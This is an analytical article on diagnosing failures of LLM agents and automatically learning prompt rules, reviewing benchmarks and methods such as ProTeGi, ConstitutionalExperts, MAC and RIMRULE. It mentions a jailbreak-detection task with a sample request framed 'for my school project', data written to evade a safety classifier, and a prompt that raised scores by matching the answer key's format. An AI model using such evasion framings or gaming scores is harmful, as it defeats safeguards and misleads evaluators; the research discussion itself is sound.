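$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)} \; t \quad \text{such that} \quad Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

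Three experts divided up the logs and marked the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases, and they discussed these until all three agreed. They then checked one another's work. The whole process took about 84 hours. The experts worked by reading the logs, so their labels are opinions about what would have happened if someone had corrected the mistake.

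GPT-4o then tried to find the agent and the step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives the percentage it got right when it also had the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
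| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| One step at a time | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Halving the log | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent at fault, but it was worse than guessing at finding the faulty step in the generated teams' runs. Without the correct answer, all three methods were worse than guessing at finding the step in these runs, even though the runs had at most ten steps. Averaged over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer, the best method for each task found the agent 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time.

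The reasoning models of the time did little better. When judging the 58 Magentic-One runs one step at a time, OpenAI's o1 found the decisive step in eight runs and DeepSeek R1 found it in four.

Later projects have trained models for this task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes one, AgenTracer, whose 8-billion-weight model beat larger models on Who&When. *StepFinder* (2026) gets extra training data by having a model invent new failed runs of a task and specify the step and agent at fault in each.

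It's hard to say how much of this reflects better diagnosis. If the labelled mistakes tend to fall at certain positions in a run, a program can score well without reading the log by always naming a likely position. *Structural Baselines Matter* therefore reports only how much a method improves on such guesses.

Some researchers also doubt that a failed run has one decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 289 expert-labelled items that allows several reasonable explanations for a failure. If experts can defend more than one answer, a low score on Who&When partly reflects how that benchmark is marked.

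### Naming the cause

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing all four abilities on the same failures. They collected 1,821 runs of six tasks, including text adventures, simulated household chores and travel planning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the failures, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the serious ones. The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, neither of which is close to the strongest models of 2026.

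Both models detected a failure in about 94% of runs, but the researchers had kept only runs that added a new failure, so a model that always reported a failure would probably have done at least as well. When told where the failure was, GPT-4.1 picked the right type from a list 55.8% of the time, and Qwen 45.1%. When the models had to detect, locate and explain the failure in turn, each completed all three steps in fewer than 30% of runs.

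The researchers also tested whether agents avoided repeating a failure. An agent first learned from a run that contained the failure, sometimes followed by several unrelated runs. It then took over another run just before a failure of the same type. For errors within a single step, agents avoided the repeat 48.5% of the time when the underlying model had fully diagnosed the earlier failure, and 37.3% of the time when it hadn't.

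Agents seem to have done worse when the model identified the right step but the wrong cause than when it missed the step. The published figures imply that they avoided repeating the error only about 21% of the time in the first case, compared with 39.6% in the second. A wrong explanation of the right step may be especially misleading because it gives the agent specific advice about the wrong problem.

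But this is only a correlation, and failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid. The model gave its diagnoses in a separate evaluation, so they weren't necessarily the lessons the agents stored. Agents also avoid many failures by luck. An agent that learned nothing between runs still avoided 15% to 58% of them, depending on the task.

### Planted faults

Researchers who plant a fault know the true cause and can check whether a model finds it. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, did this with GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reflecting on failed cases. They started with a defective prompt that scored 23.81% on GSM8K, and after GEPA's revisions accuracy fell to 13.50%.

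*Reflection in the Dark* also reports that its own method, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same defective prompt, so the task was not too hard for the model. VISTA proposes several labelled hypotheses about what is wrong, tests them on small batches of questions, and rewrites the prompt separately. However, it also uses random restarts, which could remove a planted fault without identifying it. To find out whether VISTA named the fault, someone would have to compare its hypotheses with the defect.

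GEPA can recover from other planted faults. The tests in *ESPO* started from deliberately weak prompts, including one that told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 31.12% with the weak prompts, 70.91% after GEPA's revisions and 74.67% after ESPO's. An instruction to lean one way is easy to find because it appears in the prompt and pushes the errors in one direction.

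Even here, recovery didn't require identifying the fault. GEPA's revised tweet prompt included an instruction to pay attention to sarcasm, which was unrelated to the bias the researchers had planted. COPRO, which doesn't reflect on errors, still raised the average to 50.93%.

### Testing as a substitute for diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis matters less if the system tests every rule before accepting it, as RIMRULE does. The diagnosis then only has to suggest candidate rules, and a rule that works is useful even if the diagnosis behind it was wrong.

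In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied methods that treat a model's written criticism like a gradient, the quantity that determines which way ordinary training adjusts the weights. The methods often improved performance, but the experiments suggested that the gradient analogy didn't explain why.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. Its new prompt told the model to give only the final answer in a box, with exact values instead of decimals, which turned many answers that had nearly matched the answer key into matches. The rules also worked on new problems, but the model may not have become any better at mathematics.

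Testing is best at catching rules that do obvious damage to cases like those in the test. *MAGE* (2026) describes a run of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, that cut accuracy on the training questions from 33.3% to 16.7%. The system then went back to the earlier prompt. In the same study, however, the prompts GEPA produced from 30 training examples scored 34.0% on held-out questions, while its starting prompt scored 62.4%. *MAGE* attributes the drop to a cluster of similar failures that pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy.

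A system that tests many rules will accept some by luck. Suppose 20 candidate rules have no effect, and the system scores each one on 100 cases that the model gets right 80% of the time. If the answers vary independently from run to run, the best of the 20 will typically score about 87%. A second test on fresh cases would show that the improvement was luck, but it uses more labelled data.

Diagnosis matters most when a model is proposing rules, because testing can only select from the rules proposed. If a model always attributes the shirt error to careless multiplication, testing will choose the best of its rules about multiplication. Some systems therefore try to give the rule writer better evidence. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) groups related failures and shows them next to similar successes. In the shirt example, a correct answer to a problem with a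 discount but no tax would at least suggest that the discount wasn't the difficulty.

Tests also can't show whether a rule will work in situations they don't include. The rule about the latest total would pass any number of shopping problems and still fail on simple interest. A correct diagnosis would give some idea of where the rule applies.

### A generic rule of equal length

A rule that passes a held-out test may still help for a reason unrelated to the model's diagnosis of its error. Any added instruction can change how long a model works, how it formats its answer or how carefully it reads the question. Huang and colleagues found an example in 2023. An earlier team had used self-correction to raise a score from 44.0% to 67.0% on a writing task with required words, but the correction prompt explained the task better than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put a clear explanation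 in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

A generic rule of the same length and format separates the two effects. Let $R_d$ be the rules written from a diagnosis and $R_g$ the generic ones, with $A$ as before for expected accuracy on new cases. The total gain is then

$$A(R_d) - A(\varnothing) = \big[A(R_d) - A(R_g)\big] + \big[A(R_g) - A(\varnothing)\big]$$

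Only the first bracket is the effect of what the rules say about the failures; the second is the effect of adding instructions of any kind. In the shirt example, the generic rule might tell the model to read the problem carefully and check each step. For a fair comparison, if the diagnosed rule was the best of 20 candidates, the generic rule should also be the best of 20.

A rule based on the model's diagnosis can beat a generic rule even if the diagnosis is wrong, because specific advice can help by accident. Testing for this requires a third set of rules, just as specific but written from a different problem's failures. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) makes a related comparison by showing the reflecting model made-up errors instead of real ones and keeping everything else the same.

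*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a reminder about seeing false correlations with a control of roughly equal length, an unrelated reminder to give a clear, properly formatted answer. Both changed features of the model's internal activity related to instructions, but only the reminder about false correlations substantially increased features related to analysis and causal reasoning.

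In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) used placebos to test whether models learn from information about their errors, and fixed the rules of the experiment in advance. Tiny models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, wrote computer programs for 40 tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Each condition allowed four tries per task. Models that received information about error patterns passed the tests on 10 tasks, while those that received a message of the same form without the relevant content passed on 12.

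Training the error information into the weights gave no advantage either. It produced passing programs for eight tasks, the same number as without training, while placebo training on errors assigned to the wrong tasks produced them for 10. These differences are too small to show that the placebo is better, and İşcan doesn't claim that the two kinds of training are equivalent. The programs also only had to pass the public tests, not a hidden set.

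Models this small may be unable to use the information. The training-free GRPO experiments used a similar control with the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and there the content of the lessons did matter. But that comparison doesn't show whether the lessons explained the failures correctly.

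## Editing a list of rules from classification errors

If a model often misreads its own errors, it makes sense to limit how much of the prompt each explanation can change. When the prompt is a list of separate rules, the rule writer can add, reword or delete one rule and leave the rest alone. Researchers have tested this mostly on classification, where the target model only picks a label and a program can count its mistakes.

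### Rewriting the whole prompt

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, which rewrites the whole prompt at every step. It runs the current prompt on 64 training examples and takes the errors in groups of four. For each group, a model gives four reasons why the prompt might have caused the errors, writes a new prompt to fix each problem, and paraphrases the new prompts. The system tests a random selection of these prompts and keeps the best four for the next round, for six rounds in total.

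Testing every candidate on all the training data would be expensive, so ProTeGi treats the candidates like slot machines with unknown payouts. At step $t$, it tests the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's estimated score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of examples already spent on it, and $c$ is a constant. A prompt gets more tests if it is doing well or if it has had few tests.

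The new prompt may not follow from the criticism. On ETHOS, a set of 997 online comments labeled for hate speech, the starting prompt was just a question about whether the text was hate speech. With this prompt, the model wrongly flagged a comment whose writer complained about a lenient prison sentence and asked sarcastically whether Muslim lives don't matter. The model criticized the prompt for not allowing for sarcasm and indirect language. It then left sarcasm out of the new prompt and changed the question to whether the text targeted a group by religion, gender or another personal characteristic. Pryzant and colleagues conclude that the model redefined hate speech from its own knowledge instead of using the criticism.

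A rewrite can also focus the whole prompt on a single error. Another of their tasks was to detect jailbreaks, messages meant to make a model break its own rules. After the classifier missed a request for common child-grooming techniques "for my school project", the rewritten prompt told it to look for messages about child grooming and no longer mentioned jailbreaks.

Reading the errors didn't help much on most tasks. Over 12 runs with a small testing budget, ProTeGi's average accuracy was 95% on ETHOS, compared with 94% when the model only paraphrased prompts without seeing errors. ProTeGi led by one point on detecting sarcasm in Arabic tweets, two points on detecting false political statements, and five points on detecting jailbreaks (81% against 76%). In a separate experiment, test scores on all four tasks peaked after about three rounds.

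Melcer and colleagues tested more directly whether the errors matter, by training this kind of method on deliberately wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised prompts for science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. The wrong answers didn't significantly lower test accuracy on any of them. A large drop would probably have shown up in the runs without a validation step, but the experiment could have missed a smaller one. Melcer and colleagues think the revised prompts mostly contain general advice about format and reasoning, and rarely anything learned from a particular question.

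One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles included a false rule, that the puzzles always have definite answers. The right answer is occasionally "unknown", but the model gave that answer far too often, and the false rule countered this tendency. The rule came from a run in which a judging model replaced the answer key and wrongly concluded that everyone in a puzzle was telling the truth, when one person's status couldn't be determined. Runs with the real answer key usually produced more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before answering "unknown", but the model often followed it only partly and gave up early.

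### Changing one rule at a time

Petridis, Wedin and colleagues (2024) tested ConstitutionalExperts against ProTeGi in *Constitutional Experts*. Like ProTeGi, ConstitutionalExperts searches over candidate prompts, but it restricts the edits. Its prompt lists rules under each label. For example, a rule under "True" describes comments that count as hateful, and a rule under "False" describes comments that don't.

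The system first converts the training examples into embeddings and divides them into two or three clusters of similar texts. It then builds a separate list of rules for each cluster:

1. It starts with three versions of the list and runs them on training examples.
2. For each version, it samples up to three wrong predictions. A stronger model explains why each one is wrong.
3. The stronger model proposes two changes for each error. It can edit or delete any existing rule or add a new one.
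4. The system scores the resulting lists on validation data, using ProTeGi's slot-machine procedure, and keeps the best three.

It repeats this for five rounds. Each round produces up to 18 new lists per cluster (three lists × three errors × two changes). In the main experiment, Google's text-unicorn wrote the rules and the weaker text-bison applied them.

A proposed change doesn't have to fix the error that prompted it, as long as the new list does well on the validation data.

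When a new text $x$ arrives, the system embeds it as $v(x)$, compares it with the centre $v_j$ of each cluster, and uses the rules of the closest one:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \; \cos\big(v(x),\, v_j\big)$$

Sending each input to a specialist in this way is called routing. It does not depend on how the system edits its rules, and Petridis and colleagues also added it to ProTeGi.

### Five versions of a hate-speech prompt

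Petridis and colleagues report their results as F1 scores. A true positive is a hateful comment that the model flags, a false positive is a harmless comment that it flags, and a false negative is a hateful comment that it misses. If $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of each, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose 40 out of 100 comments are hateful. The model correctly flags 34 of them, wrongly flags 11 harmless comments, and misses six hateful ones. Its F1 is $68/(68+11+6) = 0.80$. If a new rule stops it from flagging five of the harmless comments, F1 rises to $68/80 = 0.85$. The formula doesn't count harmless comments that the model doesn't flag, which makes F1 useful when there are many more harmless comments than hateful ones.

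The prompt for ETHOS improved by about this much over five published versions:

| Version | What changed | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rules: a comment is either hateful or not hateful | 0.79 |
| 2 | New rule: threats of violence against an entire group are hateful | 0.79 |
| 3 | New rule: hate speech directed at an individual is hateful | 0.81 |
| 4 | The rule for harmless comments now requires no hate speech and no threats against a group or an individual | 0.81 |
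| 5 | The first rule for hateful comments now specifies hate towards an entire group based on protected characteristics such as race, religion, sex and sexual orientation | 0.85 |

Petridis and colleagues write that each edit brought a small improvement, but two of the four edits didn't change the rounded score. Most of the gain came from the last edit, which added an ordinary definition of hate speech. ProTeGi produced nearly the same definition from the comment about the prison sentence. The model had probably already learned this definition and needed only a prompt to use it. The rule in version 3 can't have taught the model much about what hate speech is, since the rule uses the term without defining it.

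The differences are also small in absolute terms. When a dataset had no standard split, the researchers set aside a fifth of it for testing. For ETHOS, that would be about 200 comments, and a gain of 0.02 would mean classifying about four more correctly.

### Results on six datasets

The other automatic method in the comparison was Promptbreeder (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), which evolves prompts without reading errors. It keeps a population of 50 units, each with its own prompts and an instruction for changing them. It repeatedly compares two units on 100 random training questions and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. The instructions for changing prompts evolve too. The resulting prompts can be strange. The best one for grade-school mathematics was little more than the word "SOLUTION".

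Petridis and colleagues tested the three methods on six classification tasks. Two use ParlAI data, for which people wrote offensive messages to get past a safety classifier, either as single comments or within a conversation. The others cover violations of OpenAI's content policies, hate speech (ETHOS), false political statements (Liar) and sarcasm in Arabic tweets. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three runs for the automatic methods.

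| Dataset | Eight examples in the prompt | Promptbreeder | ProTeGi | ProTeGi, routed | Constitutional-Experts | Constitutional-Experts, routed | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParlAI, single | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| ParlAI, conversation | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ETHOS | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
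| Liar | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Sarcasm | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

ConstitutionalExperts reports a headline F1 improvement of 10.9%, which is the average relative gain of its routed version over whichever unrouted rival did better on each dataset. The average absolute gain is 0.06. Nearly half of the total gain comes from the ParlAI conversations, where the routed version scored 0.67 and Promptbreeder scored 0.49. The average gain on the other five datasets is 0.04.

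The researchers report a p-value of 0.016, or about one in 64, which is the chance of a fair coin landing heads six times in a row. The method beat the competing unrouted methods on all six datasets, but a p-value calculated from six wins out of six would be the same however small the wins were.

The comparison is uneven when only one method uses routing. When all of them use it, ProTeGi scores clearly higher on sarcasm, 0.74 to 0.65. Its best published prompt for that task includes an explanation that Arabic sarcasm often takes the form of exaggeration, irony or rhetorical questions. The best list from ConstitutionalExperts has one short rule for each label.

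Without routing, the two methods tie on ETHOS at 0.84. ProTeGi's best prompt there contains only a question about whether the example is hate speech and an instruction to consider the context. Since such a short prompt did as well as a list of definitions, the details of the rules probably weren't important on this dataset.

The comparison by Petridis and colleagues may not have tested Promptbreeder fairly. Promptbreeder scored 0.73 on ETHOS, below the 0.77 of a plain prompt, and it also did worse than a plain prompt on three other datasets. One of its best prompts for OpenAI's content policies opens with advice about waking up a voice assistant. But Fernando and colleagues, using a different model, report that Promptbreeder reached 89% on ETHOS, up from 80% with a handwritten prompt.

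Eight solved examples are a more demanding baseline, and the routed lists beat them on every dataset, by 0.09 on average. ProTeGi without routing barely beat the examples on average. So there is some evidence, at least with this model, that the rules added something that a handful of examples didn't.

Fine-tuning beat the lists of rules by a wide margin on both ParlAI datasets, scoring 0.95 to their 0.71 on single comments. Petridis and colleagues stress that their lists beat fine-tuning on the other four datasets, but on two of these the difference was 0.01. People wrote the ParlAI messages while trying to evade a classifier, so they are the closest of the six datasets to red teaming. It isn't encouraging that short lists of rules did worst against fine-tuning there.

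ConstitutionalExperts' advantage over ProTeGi also depends on the model that applies the rules. When text-unicorn both wrote and applied them, ConstitutionalExperts without routing still did much better on the ParlAI conversations, scoring 0.84 to ProTeGi's 0.65. On the other five datasets, the two methods were about even on average, and ProTeGi scored higher on ETHOS and sarcasm. Editing single rules may mainly help a weaker model, which could have more trouble with a long or vague prompt.

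### Do the clusters need different rules?

Routing should help if different kinds of text need different rules. Whether the clusters are really different kinds of text is another matter. The researchers used a silhouette score to choose between two and three clusters. For one example, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

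$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Values near 1 mean the clusters are well separated, and values near 0 mean they overlap. The better of the two options scored below 0.06 on five of the six datasets, so the boundaries between clusters were close to arbitrary. Only the Arabic tweets, which scored 0.20, showed some separation.

Even so, routing raised the F1 of ConstitutionalExperts by 0.01 or 0.02 on five datasets and left the sixth unchanged. It raised the F1 of ProTeGi by 0.15 on the ParlAI conversations and 0.11 on sarcasm but lowered it slightly on two others. When text-unicorn applied the rules, routing lowered the score of ConstitutionalExperts on the ParlAI conversations from 0.84 to 0.78 and made little difference on the other datasets.

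The two lists for the ParlAI conversations overlap. Petridis and colleagues see signs that one specializes in sexually explicit messages and the other in sarcastic or insulting ones, but the first list has rules about insulting and dismissive messages as well as one about sexual innuendo, and the second list covers insults and dismissiveness too. Because the lists are so similar, some of the benefit of routing may come just from training more prompts. Comparing the clusters with random groups of the same size would show whether grouping similar messages matters.

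### Rules from a single example

Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that each edit responds to a single example, and that the rule writer has no record of earlier examples or explanations. They warn that a new rule may be too specific, and that an edit may erase a still useful part of an old rule.

One of their published lists for ETHOS includes a rule that a comment is hateful if it claims that someone is faking or exaggerating a vulnerability to be lazy. That rule probably came from a single comment. It may be correct, but it can apply to very few others.

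An edited list can also contain rules that duplicate or contradict one another. In the best list for Liar, a statement counts as false under one rule if it is "true but misleading", and under another if it is true but misleading in the context in which the speaker made it. Under a third rule, the statement counts as true if it is misleading in a different context. A person couldn't apply these rules consistently, yet the method that produced them beat both of the other automatic methods on the dataset.

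Petridis and colleagues say it's unclear whether such rules hurt performance. Such rules do make the list harder to check, and readability is one of the main reasons to use a list. The model also favoured whichever label was listed first, so putting "hateful" first would make it flag more comments without any change to the rules.

To make the rules more general, they suggest writing each one from a batch of similar errors. They also suggest having the stronger model tidy the list during training.

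### Dividing the work among agents

MAC (Multi-Agent Constitutional Learning), a system from March 2026, follows some of these suggestions. It learns rules for finding private information in documents. The target model must copy out every private phrase, and a phrase counts as correct only if it matches the dataset's label exactly.

Four agents divide the work. An annotator applies the current rules to a batch of eight documents. A decision agent then looks at the numbers of false negatives and false positives, samples of each, the current rules and the recent trend. It chooses one action:

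- If the annotator mostly misses private phrases and there is room for more rules, it asks for a new rule.
- If an existing rule is too broad or too narrow, it asks for an edit.
- If false positives dominate or the list has become too long, it deletes a rule.

A rule creator writes the new rule or a rule editor revises the old one, within a length limit. Their instructions require a rule to describe what to mark and what not to mark, and forbid copying private phrases from the documents. The system keeps a change only if the score rises. It also shows the agents the changes it rejected, so that they don't propose them again.

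Tests of MAC used Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, from 3 to 14 billion weights. They compared MAC with GEPA and with MIPRO, which proposes many candidate instructions and tests combinations of them. The table gives F1 scores.

| Documents | Model size | GEPA | MIPRO | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 3B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Legal | 7B | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Legal | 14B | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
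| Finance | 3B | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Finance | 7B | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Finance | 14B | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Healthcare | 3B | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Healthcare | 7B | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Healthcare | 14B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

MAC won in eight of the nine cases. Its designers report an advantage of more than 50%, which is again a relative figure. On average, its F1 was 0.11 higher than the better rival's.

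These scores are not very stable. Another experiment tested MAC's rules with and without solved examples, and the scores without examples should match the main results. But the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.17 and 0.14 on the finance documents, compared with 0.30 in the main table. On healthcare, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.16 twice, compared with 0.27, which would put MAC below both rivals. Each test set had only 16 documents, and the models sampled their answers with a lot of randomness. Even with this variation, MAC still leads on the legal and finance documents, but not on healthcare.

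The designers may also have handicapped GEPA by limiting its reflecting model's context to 3,000 tokens. A legal document in this dataset averages about 8,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, so the model could hardly have seen two complete documents at once. MAC's rule creator received about 3,200 tokens on average in the designers' logs.

The healthcare rules show how much depends on discovering what the dataset labels as private. More than half of the text in these documents is labeled private, because the labels cover conditions, treatments and other clinical details as well as names. The 7-billion and 14-billion models wrote rules telling the annotator to mark medical conditions and treatments. The first three rules from the 3-billion model tell it to mark names, dates and identification numbers and to leave general clinical terms alone. This is a sensible idea of privacy, but it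 is nearly the opposite of how the data is labeled. GEPA won only in this case. The designers attribute the loss to the large number of overlapping categories, but the rules suggest that the small model failed to infer what "private" meant in this dataset.

GEPA can rewrite the whole prompt, which led to a different mistake. The task instructions mentioned "constitution rules", meaning MAC's list. GEPA's legal prompt with the 3-billion-parameter model changed these to a "Constitution of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms", apparently because the documents come from the European Court of Human Rights. The prompt also included a passage from one of the cases. MAC keeps the base prompt fixed, so a bad edit can affect only one rule.

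On the legal documents, rules alone still scored well below supervised fine-tuning. With the 3-billion-parameter model, MAC scored 0.36 and fine-tuning scored 0.57. A version called MAC+ reached 0.59, but it did so by fine-tuning the agents, including the annotator. On healthcare, adding five similar solved examples to the rules raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 0.16 to 0.50. The researchers don't report the score for those examples without the rules.

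They also adapted MAC to tool use, where a model has to split one request into several function calls. A 3-billion-parameter model got 82% right at the start, 87.5% with MAC's rules and 86% with GEPA's prompt. These percentages are consistent with a test of 200 requests, in which case MAC beat GEPA by three requests.

MAC addresses several of the problems that Petridis and colleagues identified. Its agents see a sample of errors of both kinds instead of one example, and they have a record of failed changes. The system also compares scores before accepting an edit, so a harmful edit is less likely to survive. This last protection may be weaker than it sounds, because MAC's agents propose one change at a time. On the logic puzzles, Melcer and colleagues found that proposing one prompt and accepting it only if it scored higher made no significant difference, while choosing the best of five new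 prompts in each round improved results.

Some rules are still too narrow. Despite the ban on copying private phrases, two of the finance rules from the 3-billion-parameter model contain the same name, email address and apparent date of birth.

The lists also contain duplicates. In one list for the finance documents, the first rule is to mark dates, times, amounts of money and names. The second is to mark names, and the third is to mark names, email addresses and phone numbers. The designers acknowledge that the smallest models repeat themselves and tend to add rules rather than edit them, but this list came from the 7-billion-parameter model.

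MAC's test for accepting edits helps keep such duplicates in place. Merging two equivalent rules shouldn't change the annotator's answers, so F1 stays the same and MAC rejects the edit. To remove duplicates, a system has to count a shorter list as an improvement in itself, as RIMRULE does by measuring description length.

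## Compressing a library of rules for tool use

*RIMRULE*, which Xiang Gao and colleagues presented in July 2026, is a system that learns rules for tool use. In tool use, a model handles a request by calling outside programs, such as a currency converter or a genealogy database. The model has to break the request into steps, choose a tool for each step and fill in the tool's inputs, or arguments. Induced rules seem well suited to this because a company's private tools often have quirks that no model could have learned in training.

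### From a failed run to an if-then rule

A model first works through the training queries with no rules or solved examples, though it can retry when a tool returns an error. If it gives a wrong answer or a tool error stops the run, the system keeps the trace, a record of the model's reasoning and tool calls. The dataset supplies a correct trace for the same query, so the rule writer can compare the two runs step by step, which it couldn't do with only an answer key.

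For one query, the model had to count the letters, leaving out the first and last, in the first name of the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. It queried a tool for the maternal grandfather and got a response that there was no data. The model should have looked up the mother and then her father. Under the rule writer's new rule, the model should work out the intermediate relationships one at a time whenever a query involves identifying a specific family relationship.

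Gao and colleagues tell the rule writer to ignore mistakes caused by earlier ones and to leave out anything specific to the query or the tool. The approach comes from explanation-based learning, a technique from the 1980s in which a program explains one example and then removes the details specific to that example.

The system keeps a rule only if it is a reasonably short if-then statement and improves the model's performance on the query that produced it. If the run is still partly wrong, the rule writer proposes more rules until the run is correct or the writer finds nothing else to fix. These checks remove useless rules, but a very narrow rule, such as one that covers only the maternal grandfathers of medieval princes, would still pass.

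A model then translates each rule into five fixed fields: its broad topic, the situation it covers, the action it calls for, how strongly it applies and the category of tool. Each field takes its values from a closed list, which a model compiled from the rules. For the family rule, the topic is family relationships, the tool category is genealogy queries, and the actions include breaking down the query. The system uses the fields to measure rules on the same scale and look them up, but the target model still reads the rule in English.

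### What a rule costs

*RIMRULE* uses minimum description length (MDL), a principle that treats learning as compression, to choose which rules to keep. Grünwald explains the principle in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with strings of 10,000 bits. A one-line program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times, but the shortest program that prints a string produced by coin tosses is almost certain to be about as long as the string, because there is no pattern to exploit.

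Minimum description length (MDL) selects the hypothesis with the lowest sum of its own length and the length of the data when described with its help. This penalizes both long hypotheses that fit every accidental detail in the data and short, crude ones that leave many errors to describe.

Here the hypothesis is a library of rules $H$. If $\ell(r)$ is the number of tokens in the symbolic form of rule $r$, and the library corrects $k$ of the $n$ training failures, the total cost is

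$$\text{MDL}(H) = \alpha \sum_{r \in H} \ell(r) \; - \; \Big[k \ln \hat{p} + (n-k)\ln(1-\hat{p})\Big], \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the weight on each token. The remaining term, the data term, is roughly the length of a message listing which failures the library corrects and which it doesn't.

The system starts with the full pool of rules. For each rule, it tries deleting it or generalizing it from a single tool to a category of tools, and keeps the better edit if it lowers the overall objective. It stops when no edit lowers the objective further.

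In an invented case with 100 failures, 60 of them corrected, and $\alpha = 0.05$, the data cost is 67.30. Deleting a 12-token rule saves $12 \times 0.05 = 0.60$, and the table shows how the total changes.

| Corrections lost with the rule | Corrections left | Change in data cost | Change in total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | +0.38 | −0.22 | Delete |
| 5 | 55 | +1.51 | +0.91 | Keep |
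| 20 | 40 | 0.00 | −0.60 | Delete |
| 25 | 35 | −2.56 | −3.16 | Delete |

Deleting a rule that corrects one failure and keeping one that corrects five are both reasonable, because only the second is worth its length. But the formula also deletes rules that correct 20 or 25 failures, which would be the best in the library.

### When losing corrections lowers the cost

These decisions go wrong because the data cost depends on how predictable the list of corrections is, and a list with almost no corrections is as predictable as a list with almost nothing else. The cost peaks when the library corrects exactly half of the failures. Losing one correction changes it by about

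$$\ln \frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

which is 2.2 when the library corrects 90% of the failures, 0.4 at 60% and zero at 50%. Below half it is negative, so losing corrections lowers the data cost and the formula rewards deletion twice.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting nothing would minimize the data cost. They say this never happens in practice because the search starts from a high-performing set of rules, where losing corrections raises the data cost sharply. That is true when the rules correct about 90% of cases, less true at 60%, and false below half. An empty library has a total cost of zero, the lowest the formula allows, so the more global search they suggest as future work would delete every rule if it truly minimized the formula.

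The reply therefore depends on how many training failures the rules corrected. *RIMRULE* doesn't report this number or the value of $\alpha$, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. On ToolHop, one of its two benchmarks, a small Llama 3.2 model got 26.5% of random test queries right without rules, so it probably failed about 290 of the 392 training queries. Those failures produced 72 accepted rules, which corrected at most a quarter of the failures if each rule fixed only the one it came from. To correct half, the rules would also have had to fix about a third of the rest. On the random test queries, the 72 rules raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

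Yet if the rules had corrected fewer than half, the search should have kept deleting rules until few were left, but it stopped at 67. Perhaps the rules worked much better on the training failures than on the test queries. Or the experiments may have used a different cost function from the published one, or counted only the failures that had produced a usable rule. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

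A simple fix would be to add a fixed penalty to the library's score for each failure it leaves uncorrected. Losing a correction would then always worsen the score. This is also closer to Grünwald's account, in which a hypothesis saves space because only its errors still need to be described.

*SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a different data cost. Its web agents store skills, which are short programs for jobs such as filling in a passenger's details. The data cost is the total length of the shortest programs that reproduce the agents' past successful runs using stored skills and basic actions such as clicking. Deleting a useful skill can only make those programs longer. The system also rejects any edit that lowers the success rate on held-out tasks.

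*RIMRULE* has no held-out check at this stage, because it uses the same failures to write the rules, prune them and choose $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues argue that this still measures generalization, since each rule is tested on failures other than those it was written from. Such a test can detect rules that are too narrow, but because it includes only failures, it can't detect rules that break queries the model already got right.

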